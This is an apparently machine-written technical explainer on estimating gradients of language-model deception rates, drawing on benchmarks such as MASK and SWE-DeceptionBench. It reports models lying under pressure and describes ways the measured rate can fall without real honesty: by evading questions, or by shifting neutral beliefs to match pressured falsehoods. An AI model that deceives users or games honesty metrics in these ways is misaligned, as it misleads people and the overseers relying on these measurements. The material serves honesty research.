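# Differentiable surrogates for deception rates in language models

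## Why does a rate of lying answers have no usable gradient?

A deception rate is the fraction of a language model's answers that a judge labels deceptive. AI safety researchers use it to compare models and to find out whether training made a model more or less honest. The rate is based on a count of answers, and a small change to the model usually leaves that count unchanged. Most tools for training and analysing neural networks need a quantity that responds to every small change. Researchers therefore replace the rate with a differentiable surrogate, a smooth quantity that they hope rises and falls with it.

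The practice is older than language models. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes surrogates for a classifier's error rate. The stochastic gradient method, the standard way to train, makes no progress on the raw count of errors, so practitioners minimise a substitute such as the logistic loss and hope that the number of errors falls too.

### From parameters to a reply

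A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a prompt and the text so far, the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T controls how far the probability spreads beyond the top token. Sampling at T = 1 draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. As T shrinks toward 0, nearly all the probability moves to the token with the largest logit, and at "temperature 0" the software normally takes that token. This is called greedy decoding, and it is an arg-max over the logits, meaning it picks whichever token has the largest one. Both methods build the reply one token at a time.

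The gradient of a quantity with respect to θ, written ∇, lists how fast the quantity changes as each parameter changes. Each training step computes the gradient of a loss L, which is low when the model's outputs fit its training data, and moves θ a small distance in the opposite direction.

### How researchers count lies

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief, made so that someone will accept it as true. Their test therefore needs a belief to compare against. They ask the model about a proposition in a neutral setting, three times over, and for yes/no propositions they add related questions to check that the answers hang together. Then they put the model under pressure, with a prompt that gives it some reason to state a falsehood. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a ready-made implementation of the benchmark,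 includes an item that casts the model as a communications officer whose client faces reports of ballot fraud; the prompt demands a bare yes or no. A judge, which is another language model, extracts from each answer the value it gives to the proposition, and a program compares the two values. A mismatch is a lie. (The scenarios supply the intent to mislead; the procedure does not check for it reply by reply.)

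Among the early-2025 models that Ren and colleagues highlight, the deception rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Automated labels agreed with manual ones 86.4% of the time in a 150-example check. Evasive answers and cases where the model showed no stable belief do not count as lies, so a model can lower its deception rate by dodging more questions. These responses make up roughly 25–35% of the total, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard.

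*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts deceptive replies to software engineering tasks. Half of the tasks contain requirements that cannot all be met. A reply to one of these is deceptive if the model's written reasoning recognises the conflict but its answer still presents the goal as achievable ("active deception"). In the other half, the user openly asks for help in misleading someone, for instance with invented test results, and any reply that gives substantial help counts ("passive deception"). Each type has 60 tasks, given in both Chinese and English, so each model produces 120 replies per type when the prompt adds no reward or pressure. Every rate is therefore a multiple of 1/120, or 0.83 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8's active rate of 3.33% represents four deceptive replies, and GPT-5.5's 2.50% represents three. The judge matched human labels on 94 of 100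 replies, so a difference of one reply means very little.

Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever a model's interface allows it, so their figures for those models come close to a *greedy rate*, the fraction of prompts on which the model's reply is deceptive when it always picks the most likely token. The alternative is the *expected deception rate*, D, which is the probability that the judge labels a randomly sampled reply deceptive, averaged over prompts.

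Ren and colleagues ran MASK's pressure prompts ten times each and counted a prompt if any of the ten replies was a lie. This raised GPT-4o's lying rate from 44.5% to 63.0%. The two rates would match if GPT-4o gave the same verdict on every run, so on roughly a fifth of the prompts, possibly more, it lies on some runs and not on others. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that, with five samples per scenario at temperature 1.0, deceptive recommendations often became honest on resampling, while honest ones flipped much less. For prompts with mixed results, a greedy rate records a single verdict and discards the probability of a lie.

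### Where the jumps come from

If a prompt has only two possible replies, a lie and the truth, the softmax at temperature T gives the lie a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), where m is the lie's logit minus the truth's.

| Logit gap m | Greedy rate | Probability of the lie, T = 1 | Probability of the lie, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.119 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.269 |
| 0 | tie | 0.500 | 0.500 |
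| +0.1 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.731 |

Suppose a training step raises m from −0.2 to −0.1. The sampled probability of a lie rises from 0.450 to 0.475, but the truth still has the larger logit, so the greedy rate stays at 0. It would also stay at 0 if the step lowered m to −5. Just past the tie, the greedy rate jumps to 1, while the sampled probability is only slightly above one half. The greedy rate's derivative is therefore zero at every m except 0, where it does not exist. Lowering the temperature makes the sampled probability curve steeper near the tie and flatter elsewhere. At T = 0.01 and m = −0.2, the probability of a lie is about two in a billion.

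The same is true of longer replies. Greedy decoding builds a reply in a finite number of steps, picking the highest-scoring token at each one. Unless two tokens tie exactly for the highest score at some step, a small enough change in θ leaves every pick the same, so the text and its label don't change. When a change in θ does alter one token, every token after it can change too.

Error counts in machine translation have the same staircase shape. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, moved a system's weights along a straight line and tracked which candidate translation scored highest. Each candidate's score was a linear function of the position on that line, so the top candidate changed only where two candidates' scores crossed, and the error count was constant between crossings. They needed no gradient because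 they could compute all the crossings and pick the interval with the fewest errors. This method depends on scores that are linear in the weights. A language model's logits are not linear in its parameters, and there are billions of directions to search.

The gradient is missing because the number of prompts is finite, as well as because of the arg-max. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, point out that a classifier's error rate on a finite training set is a step function of its parameters, with gradient 0 almost everywhere, whereas its error rate over a smooth population is differentiable at most parameter values. With a continuum of inputs, some always lie on the decision boundary, and a small change in θ moves a small fraction of inputs across it. The greedy deception rate over an imagined continuum of prompts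 could have a gradient for the same reason, and only the prompts near a tie would contribute to it. A benchmark with 120 prompts will almost never have a prompt exactly at a tie.

The judge adds its own cut-off. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, have a judge score honesty from 0 to 100. If such a score is turned into a yes/no label at 50, a reply that slides from 90 to 55 leaves the rate unchanged. Using the graded score directly would not solve the problem under greedy decoding, because a small change in θ produces the same text, which gets the same score. The result would still change in steps, though of more varied sizes. With sampled replies, D is smooth even with yes/no labels, because it is a sum of smooth probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed 0 or 1. However, the cut-off still discards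 information about how bad a reply was.

No derivative passes back to θ through the score of a particular text the model has drawn, but the expected score does have a derivative. Some papers attribute the problem to sampling itself. For example, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a judged safety score non-differentiable because generation draws discrete tokens. That is correct for the score of a particular text but too strong for the expected score.

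In practice, the steps in a greedy rate are slightly blurred, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can depend on which other requests share the machine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt for which Qwen3-8B's greedy output changed from token 58 onward when the prompt was run in a batch of eight identical copies instead of alone. Rounding only matters when the top two tokens have almost equal probabilities, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that this happens often in reasoning models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which studies refusals of harmful requests rather than deception, reports that verdicts flip between runs at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. This noise makes a greedy rate harder to reproduce and provides no gradient.

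### What the gradient is for

The obvious use for a gradient of the deception rate is training a model not to deceive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a model writes several replies to each prompt, a judge labels them truthful, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers keep the prompts that yield both a truthful and a deceptive reply. Preference learning then uses pairs of truthful and deceptive replies to make one kind more likely than the other. The labels have no gradient, so preference learning needs the gradient of some other quantity to turn them into a change in θ.

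Gradients can also help trace a behaviour to the data that caused it. Herbster and colleagues tested a Llama-3.3-70B model that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its MASK honesty score (one minus the lie rate) was 46.2%, against 56.3% for the original model. The two scores are not enough to identify which training examples caused the drop. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) addresses this kind of question for safety in general, using a first-order expansion to assign each training sample a risk score.

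The same expansion addresses a question one might ask before taking a training step at all: will this step make the model more deceptive? A gradient step of size η on the loss L moves the parameters from θ to θ − η∇L. For a small displacement δ, a smooth quantity D changes by ⟨∇D, δ⟩, where the inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Putting in δ = −η∇L gives

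change in D ≈ −η⟨∇D, ∇L⟩

with an error of order η². *GRACE* (2026), a method for selecting reasoning data, derives the same expression for an arbitrary target loss. If the inner product is negative, the step that lowers L raises D.

For a model with two parameters, where ∇D = (0.2, −0.3), ∇L = (−2, −1) and η = 0.01, the inner product of the gradients is −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the formula predicts that D rises by 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. If D were the greedy rate, ∇D would be zero and the formula would predict no change for every loss and dataset, even a dataset that makes the model lie more.

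The formula assumes plain gradient descent, which few people use on language models. Common optimisers rescale the gradient, in effect multiplying it by a matrix P, so the prediction becomes −η⟨∇D, P∇L⟩. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of privacy, notes that this need not have the same sign as the plain version. In the two-parameter model, switching to Adam, a standard optimiser, is enough to flip the sign. On the first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by roughly its absolute value, which turns (−2, −1) into (−1, −1). The inner product is now −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, so D falls by 0.001, whereas under plain gradient descent it rises with the same data and loss. Anyone who applies the formula to a real training run has to use the step that the optimiser actually takes and recompute it as θ moves.

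### What it means for a surrogate to track the rate

A surrogate S is useful if it tracks the deception rate. Tracking can mean that S and the rate rise and fall together, that their gradients point in the same direction, or that they rank models in the same order after training.

S and the measured rate agree in sign if a single change to the model raises both or lowers both. This check works with any measured rate, greedy or sampled, but is inconclusive if the rate did not change. Agreement in gradient direction is measured at one setting of θ, usually by the cosine between ∇S and ∇D, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. This measure requires D because the greedy rate has no gradient to compare. Agreement in ranking compares the order of a set of finished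 models sorted by S with their order sorted by the measured rate.

A surrogate S can be good enough to train against and still be a poor measure of how other training changes the deception rate D. Let ∇S = (1, 0) and ∇D = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. A small step along −∇S lowers both S and D, so training against S is reasonable, at least for one step. But a small step in the direction (1, −1) raises S and lowers D, because 0.6 − 0.8 is negative. Some step like this exists whenever the two gradients do not point in exactly the same direction, and training on an unrelated loss may well take it. An excellent gradient at the start of training also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will rank finished models correctly, because thousands of steps will have changed θ. Even a crude surrogate may rank them correctly if the models differ enough.

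## What is the exact gradient of the expected deception rate?

The expected deception rate D has an exact gradient, and researchers can estimate it from sampled replies and their labels without differentiating the judge. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and J(x, y) for the judge's label, which is 1 for a deceptive reply and 0 for any other. The rate on a single prompt is

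D(x) = Σ_y π(y|x) J(x, y)

and D is the average of D(x) over the prompts.

Only π depends on the parameters θ. It is a product of softmax probabilities, one for each token in the reply, and a cap on reply length keeps the sum finite, so D(x) is smooth at any positive temperature. (This takes for granted that the logits vary smoothly with θ. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and a small change in θ can switch a token to a different subnetwork and make the logits jump.)

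This still holds if the judge is inconsistent. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) allows for randomness in a network's inputs, in its outputs and in the reward for a given input and output. The expected reward is still a deterministic function of the weights if the inputs and rewards come from fixed distributions. If a judge gives different verdicts on the same text, J is its average verdict on that text.

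### The score-function identity

D(x) has too many terms to add up one by one, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens. The score-function identity rewrites the gradient of this sum as an average over replies sampled from the model, and the derivation takes three steps.

1. Differentiate the sum term by term. J does not depend on θ, so ∇D(x) = Σ_y J(x, y) ∇π(y|x).
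2. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π.
3. Substitute this into the sum: ∇D(x) = Σ_y π(y|x) J(x, y) ∇log π(y|x).

The last line is an average over sampled replies:

∇D(x) = E[J(x, y) s(x, y)], where s(x, y) = ∇log π(y|x)

The vector s is the score of the reply, the direction in parameter space that raises the reply's log-probability fastest. It is the sum of one gradient per token, and ordinary fine-tuning on that reply would push the model in the same direction. Davis and Recht (2025) remark in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that this is why most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model writes its own training examples.

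According to the survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), several groups derived the identity in the 1960s, one of them for the design of stable nuclear reactors. Williams brought it to neural networks under the name REINFORCE and proved that the average update points in a direction that increases the expected reward. With a single learning rate for all weights, the average update is exactly proportional to the gradient. Williams also gave a version for episodes with many time steps, which sums the log-probability derivatives over steps as s does over tokens. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for language models with 0/1 labels from a judge, the policy gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy. The proof requires replies sampled from the current model and leaves out the normalisation, clipping and drift penalties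 that practical algorithms add. The label in that paper means "correct", but the algebra is the same for a label that means "deceptive".

The expected score over replies to a prompt is zero, because Σ_y π s = Σ_y ∇π = ∇1 = 0. So ∇D(x) also equals −E[(1 − J) s], where only replies the judge did not label deceptive contribute. The gradient is therefore the covariance between label and score, and it is zero for any prompt whose replies all get the same label.

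Programmers usually estimate this gradient by holding the sampled replies fixed and differentiating J log π(y|x). Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) call such a function a "surrogate loss" in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. Its gradient at the current θ is right on average, but its value is not an estimate of D. For a single deceptive reply with a log-probability of −40, the function equals −40 whatever the deception rate is, so plotting it during training does not show whether the model is lying more.

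### Deceptive replies against honest ones

On a single prompt, the identity has other forms that are easier to interpret. Here D means D(x), and "honest" describes any reply the judge labels 0.

Dividing ∇D by D gives the gradient of log D. Since J is 1 for deceptive replies and 0 for the rest, E[J s] / D is the average score over the deceptive replies alone. Call this average S_lie. The same argument for honest replies gives their average score, S_hon, as the gradient of log(1 − D). The log-odds of deception is log D − log(1 − D), so its gradient is the difference between the two averages. Finally, the derivative of a probability with respect to its own log-odds is D(1 − D). Williams's logistic unit, which outputs 1 with a probability set by a logistic function, has the same factor. Altogether, for D strictly between 0 and 1:

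- ∇log D = S_lie
- ∇log-odds = S_lie − S_hon
- ∇D = D(1 − D)(S_lie − S_hon)

Davis and Recht derive the first of these for correct answers, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it as a theorem. Moya, Thornley and Lin derive the log-odds form in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). They study training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers, and compare the average score of those wrong answers with that of correct ones.

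Suppose a prompt has only four possible replies, and the model's parameters are their four logits at temperature 1. Two replies are lies, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. One is the truth, with probability 0.2, and one is an evasion, with probability 0.5. The judge does not count evasions as lies, so D = 0.3 and D(1 − D) = 0.21.

| Derivative with respect to the logit of | Lie A (0.2) | Lie B (0.1) | Truth (0.2) | Evasion (0.5) |
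|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_lie = ∇log D | 0.467 | 0.233 | −0.200 | −0.500 |
| S_hon | −0.200 | −0.100 | 0.086 | 0.214 |
| S_lie − S_hon = ∇log-odds | 0.667 | 0.333 | −0.286 | −0.714 |
| ∇D | 0.140 | 0.070 | −0.060 | −0.150 |

Weighting each lie's own score by its probability gives the same bottom row, as the identity requires.

The bottom row also shows how a model trained by gradient descent on D would learn to lie less. The evasion's logit would rise two and a half times as fast as the truth's, only because evasion is already more common. Moya and colleagues work through the same effect with answers that are correct, wrong but accepted, or rejected. When the wrong answers that the checker accepts are more common than the correct ones, training on the checker's reward increases their share of accepted answers. They add that this happens because their parameters are the logits themselves,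 and that a neural network need not follow the pattern. If a network did follow it, the model would learn to dodge questions, even though the gradient of D would be exact for the judged rate throughout training.

### Which prompts count most

Averaging over prompts gives

∇D = average over x of D(x)(1 − D(x)) (S_lie(x) − S_hon(x))

The factor D(x)(1 − D(x)) is 0.25 when the model lies half the time, 0.09 when it lies 10% or 90% of the time, and about 0.01 when it lies 1% or 99% of the time. The gradient of D therefore comes mostly from prompts on which the lying rate is far from both 0% and 100%, unless the difference in scores is much larger on the others. For GPT-4o, many of these prompts would be among the MASK prompts on which ten repeated runs gave a mixture of lies and other answers.

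If three prompts have deception rates of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98 and identical score differences, the prompt at 0.5 contributes 86% of the gradient. The other two contribute 7% each, even though the model almost never lies on one and nearly always lies on the other.

The gradient correctly predicts that a tiny training step barely changes a rate of 0.98, but it can mislead for a larger step. If training lowers the log-odds of lying by 4 on every prompt, the rate of 0.98 falls to 0.47, a drop of 0.51. The gradient predicts a drop of only 4 × 0.0196, or about 0.08. On the middle prompt, it overestimates the drop, predicting 1.0 when the actual drop is 0.48.

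Other functions of D(x) weight the prompts differently. Davis and Recht show that several popular training algorithms each maximise the average of some increasing function h of a prompt's success rate. Vanilla REINFORCE uses the rate itself. Rejection sampling, which trains only on successful replies, comes close to its logarithm. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that divides each reward's distance from its group's mean by the group's standard deviation, comes close to the arcsine of its square root. Dividing by the variance instead gives something close to the log-odds. Applied to deception, each h multiplies the score difference S_lie − S_hon by a different weight:

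| Quantity averaged over prompts | Weight on a prompt | D(x) = 0.01 | D(x) = 0.5 | D(x) = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(x) | D(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 arcsin √D(x) | √(D(1 − D)) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| log D(x) | 1 − D | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| log-odds of D(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On one prompt, all four gradients point in the same direction, since each h increases with D(x). Over several prompts, a training step can raise the average of one h and lower the average of another, even though all four gradients are exact. Suppose a model lies half the time on prompt A and 1% of the time on prompt B, and a training step raises the log-odds of lying by 0.1 on A and lowers it by 0.2 on B. To first order, D rises by 0.012, while the average of log D(x) falls by 0.074 and the average log-odds falls by 0.05.

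The same caution applies to code borrowed from a training library. Yang and colleagues prove that GRPO's normalisation preserves the expected direction of the gradient on each problem and changes only its length. But changing these lengths can change the direction of the average over problems, so a normalised gradient is not generally parallel to ∇D. The theorem also requires 0/1 labels. They give a counterexample for graded rewards, so the result may not hold for a judge that scores honesty from 0 to 100.

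Researchers disagree about which weighting is best for training. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the plain rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for the logarithm, which puts more weight on problems that a model rarely solves, and reports up to twentyfold gains over GRPO in test-time scaling efficiency on mathematical reasoning. The same argument applies to deception if rare lies matter a great deal, because under the logarithm a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 1% to 10%. But predicting a published deception rate requires the plain average, since only that has the right gradient.

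### What temperature does

The expected deception rate D and its gradient both depend on the sampling temperature T. If the only possible replies are one lie and one truthful reply, and m is the lie's logit minus the truthful reply's, the derivative of D with respect to m is D(1 − D) / T.

| Logit gap m | Derivative at T = 1 | Derivative at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.197 | 0.00045 |
| −0.1 | 0.249 | 1.97 |
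| 0 | 0.250 | 2.50 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes the derivative ten times larger at a tie and more than 400 times smaller at a gap of −1. As the temperature approaches zero, D approaches the greedy rate, which is a step function.

Schulman and colleagues note that the score-function estimator has no deterministic limit, and the two-reply case shows why. At T = 1 and m = −1, the model lies in 27% of its replies, and the score of a lie with respect to m is 0.73. At T = 0.1, it lies about once in 22,000 replies, and the score of that lie is about 10. As the temperature falls further, the lies that contribute to the estimate become rarer and their scores grow larger.

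When a model has several ways to lie, a gradient computed at T = 1 can have the wrong sign for the deception rate at a lower temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives lie A with probability 0.35, lie B with probability 0.25 and the truth with probability 0.40. A training step raises lie A's logit by 0.01 and lowers lie B's by 0.02. At T = 1, D falls from 0.600 to 0.599. At T = 0.1, lie B has a probability of only 0.007, so the change to lie A dominates and D rises from 0.21 to 0.23. Researchers who want to predict a benchmark result therefore need to sample replies and compute the scores at the benchmark's own temperature. If they sample at 0.7 but take log-probabilities at 1, the result is generally not the gradient of the deception rate at either temperature.

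### Why top-p sampling brings back jumps

Many systems do not sample from the full softmax. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) gives the usual definitions of two alternatives. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

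Consider top-p sampling with p = 0.9 when the first token decides whether the reply will be true, evasive or a lie. If the three probabilities are 0.600, 0.301 and 0.099, the first two add up to 0.901, so the sampler discards the lie and D(x) is 0. If a training step changes the second probability to 0.299 and the third to 0.101, the first two add up to 0.899, so the sampler keeps all three tokens and D(x) jumps to 0.101. Before the jump, the gradient is zero and the model never samples the lie, so the estimator can't detect that the jump is near. Top-k sampling has similar jumps when the kth and (k+1)th most likely tokens swap ranks.

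These jumps break the derivation at its first step. Schulman and colleagues state that the identity holds only if the probability of each outcome is continuous in θ. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives a textbook example in which ignoring a similar requirement reverses the sign. If a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, its average is θ/2, which rises at a rate of 1/2 as θ grows, but the score formula gives −1/2. The formula accounts for the fall in probability density as the range widens, but not for the larger numbers that become possible. Truncated sampling carries a similar risk on a large set of prompts. The average rate may look smooth because its many jumps are small and scattered, but the score formula omits the part of the slope that comes from those jumps.

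*Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with slightly out-of-date samples, describes two ways to deal with truncation. The first is to record which tokens the sampler kept at each step and compute the training log-probabilities over only those tokens. This makes the sampling and training probabilities consistent, but it treats the set of kept tokens as fixed, so it still misses the jumps. The second, used in the paper's experiments, is to turn truncation off and sample at temperature 1. This also makes D smooth, but D may then differ from the rate that users of a truncated model encounter.

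### When a lie means contradicting the model's own belief

So far, J has depended on the reply alone. In MASK and similar tests, it also depends on the belief that the same model states in a neutral setting. A change to θ can then change a reply's label without changing the reply. This violates Williams's condition that the reward for a given input and output comes from a fixed distribution.

The remedy is to treat the belief answer as another sampled reply. Let b be the model's answer to a neutral prompt x₀, let y be its reply to the pressure prompt x, and let J(y, b) be 1 if the two conflict. The model samples them separately, so

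D(x) = Σ_b Σ_y π(b|x₀) π(y|x) J(y, b)

Both probabilities now depend on θ. The gradient of their product is the product itself multiplied by the sum of the two scores, which gives

∇D(x) = E[J(y, b) (∇log π(y|x) + ∇log π(b|x₀))]

If the test includes several belief questions, the second term is the sum of their scores. The conditional and log-odds forms still hold, with a pair (y, b) in place of a reply and the pair's total score in place of s. Benchmarks that compare a model's written reasoning with its final answer need no extra term, because both are part of one sampled text.

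Schulman and colleagues prove that, in general, every sampled quantity that depends directly on θ and affects the outcome contributes its own score term to the gradient. *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) applies this rule to a system in which one model describes an image and another answers questions from the description. If the two models share parameters, an unbiased gradient needs a second score term for the answering model.

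The belief term can determine whether the deception rate is predicted to rise or fall. Suppose the model affirms a true proposition with probability 0.9 in the neutral setting but only 0.2 under pressure. The two answers conflict with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. The derivative of this rate is −0.128 with respect to the log-odds of affirming under pressure, and +0.054 with respect to the log-odds of affirming in the neutral setting. Now suppose that training on accurate documents raises the log-odds by 0.01 under pressure and by 0.04 in the neutral setting. With the full gradient, the predicted change in the deception rate is a rise of 0.0009. Without the belief term, it is a fall of 0.0013. The rate rises because the model's neutral answers become more truthful faster than its answers under pressure do, so the two conflict more often.

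Predicting how a belief-based benchmark will respond to training therefore requires both terms. The belief term also explains results that could be mistaken for progress in honesty. If fine-tuning on false documents changes the model's neutral answers to match what it already says under pressure, the measured lie rate falls even though the model's statements under pressure are as false as before. When a benchmark uses greedy decoding to get belief answers, this effect comes in jumps and has no gradient, for the same reason as the greedy deception rate.

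The belief term is harmful when training against deception. In the example, gradient descent on the full D lowers the probability of affirming the true proposition in the neutral setting, because a false reply that matches a false belief counts as honest. *Clarification as Supervision* avoids the second score term by using a frozen copy of the model for the later step. Here, a frozen copy can likewise supply the belief answers, so that only the reply's score term remains. This gives the exact gradient of a different rate, the probability that the trained model contradicts what the frozen copy believed. The two rates diverge as training changes the model's own beliefs, and researchers have to ask the belief questions again to measure the difference.

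## How well can that gradient be estimated when lies are rare?

The score-function estimate of ∇D is right on average, but a single estimate depends on which lies the sample contains. If a model lies in 0.1% of its replies, a sample of 64 contains no lies about 94% of the time, and the estimate is then exactly zero. Researchers have used this estimator to train models against common forms of deception, but rare lies require either far more samples or a way of producing lies on purpose.

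### From the identity to an algorithm

For each prompt, the standard algorithm has four steps.

1. Sample k replies from the current model.
2. Have the judge give each reply a 0/1 label J_j.
3. Subtract a baseline b from every label.
4. Multiply each difference by that reply's score s_j and average the results: (1/k) Σ_j (J_j − b) s_j.

Averaging over prompts gives the estimate of ∇D.

The expected score is zero, so the baseline does not change the average of the estimate as long as b does not depend on the reply it is paired with. The baseline is meant to reduce noise, but it barely helps when lies are rare. If the scores of lies and honest replies have the same mean squared length, setting b = D multiplies the mean squared length of each term by 1 − D. This is a tenfold reduction for a model that lies 90% of the time, but only a 0.1% reduction at a lie rate of 0.1%.

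Since D is unknown, the algorithm has to estimate b from the sample. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses the common leave-one-out baseline, which is the average label of the other k − 1 replies. If one of eight replies is a lie, it gets a weight of 1 and each honest reply gets −1/7.

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group instead, which gives weights of 7/8 and −1/8. This average includes the reply's own label, so it breaks the independence condition, but the resulting bias is small. Yang and colleagues show that, for a group of k replies, the group-average weights are 1 − 1/k times the leave-one-out weights. With eight replies, the estimate on average points in the right direction but is 12.5% too short. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's labels, here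 0.33, which makes the weights 2.65 and −0.38.

If every reply in a group gets the same label, every weight is zero under both baselines and the group contributes nothing. This happens with eight lies as well as with eight honest replies. The probability that a group contains both labels is 1 − (1 − D)^k − D^k:

| Lie rate D | Groups of 8 with both labels | Groups of 64 with both labels | Replies needed to measure D to within 10% |
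|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | nearly 100% | 100 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% | 900 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 99,900 |

### How the error grows

The last column of the table comes from the standard error of a proportion. With n replies, the measured lie rate has a standard deviation of √(D(1 − D)/n). Dividing by D gives a relative error of √((1 − D)/(nD)), which for rare lies is about one over the square root of the expected number of lies. Getting the relative error down to 10% therefore requires about 100 lies, regardless of how many honest replies are in the sample.

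The gradient is harder to estimate than the rate because lies differ in their scores. Take one direction in parameter space, and let the lies' scores along it have mean μ and standard deviation cμ. Without a baseline, each reply contributes J·s, which has mean Dμ and mean square Dμ²(1 + c²). The relative error of the average over n replies is then

√( ((1 + c²)/D − 1) / n )

If every lie had the same score, c would be 0 and estimating the gradient would take the same number of replies as estimating the rate. With c = 3 and a lie rate of 0.1%, estimating the gradient with a relative error of 10% takes about a million replies, ten times as many as estimating the rate to the same relative error.

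Yang and colleagues measured this kind of noise for correct answers to mathematics problems. Their method, GradAlign, picks training problems whose policy gradients point in roughly the same direction as the gradient on a small trusted validation set. They computed the cosine between the two gradients for each problem, repeated this with freshly sampled answers, and correlated the two sets of cosines. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math-Instruct, the correlation was 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. They regard 0.49 as good enough because GradAlign only has to rank problems. Predicting whether a training step will raise or lower a lie rate could require a less noisy estimate, particularly if the predicted change is small. At a lie rate of 0.1%, even 512 replies would contain only about 0.5 lies on average.

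Errors by the judge do more harm when lies are rare. Suppose a judge catches every lie but also flags 1% of honest replies. If the true lie rate is 0.1%, about ten of every eleven flagged replies are honest. If the false alarms are random, they shrink the expected gradient by only 1% and leave its direction unchanged, but they add enough noise that reaching the same accuracy takes about eleven times as many replies. If the false alarms are systematic, for example because the judge tends to flag replies that hedge, the estimated gradient mostly reflects hedging.

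### The gradient itself shrinks

Even with unlimited samples, the factor D(1 − D) keeps the gradient small on prompts that almost always get the same label. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound for any reward between −1 and 1. If V(x) is the expected reward on prompt x, then

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ σ^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the reply in tokens, σ is the standard deviation of the reward over sampled replies, and γ is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can be magnified in the logits. If σ is close to zero, so is the gradient.

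For 0/1 labels, σ is √(D(1 − D)). The factor σ^(2/3) falls from 0.63 at a lie rate of 50% to 0.10 at a rate of 0.1%, so the bound shrinks only about sixfold. The log-odds form of ∇D gives a tighter limit. At temperature 1, each token adds at most √2·γ to the length of a reply's score, so the difference between the average scores of lies and honest replies is at most 2√2·Lγ, and

‖∇D(x)‖ ≤ 2√2 L γ D(1 − D)

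Between lie rates of 50% and 0.1%, this limit falls 250-fold.

Both bounds are the same for a lie rate of 99.9% as for 0.1%. Razin and colleagues stress that the gradient can vanish even when the expected reward is far from its best value, for instance when training is meant to reverse something the model already does consistently. Policy gradients therefore correct an ingrained lie almost as little as one the model hardly ever tells. The same holds for PPO, another widely used algorithm, at the start of each iteration. The Adam optimiser does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and low-variance prompts still contribute a negligible share of it.

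Razin and colleagues looked for prompts with near-zero reward variation in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks that does not measure deception, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of its seven datasets had many such prompts with a poor average reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved the reward on them. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and adding a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning worked better, since its gradient does not vanish in the same way. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them. For an ingrained lie, the equivalent would be to train the model briefly on written honest replies until it sometimes produces them on its own.

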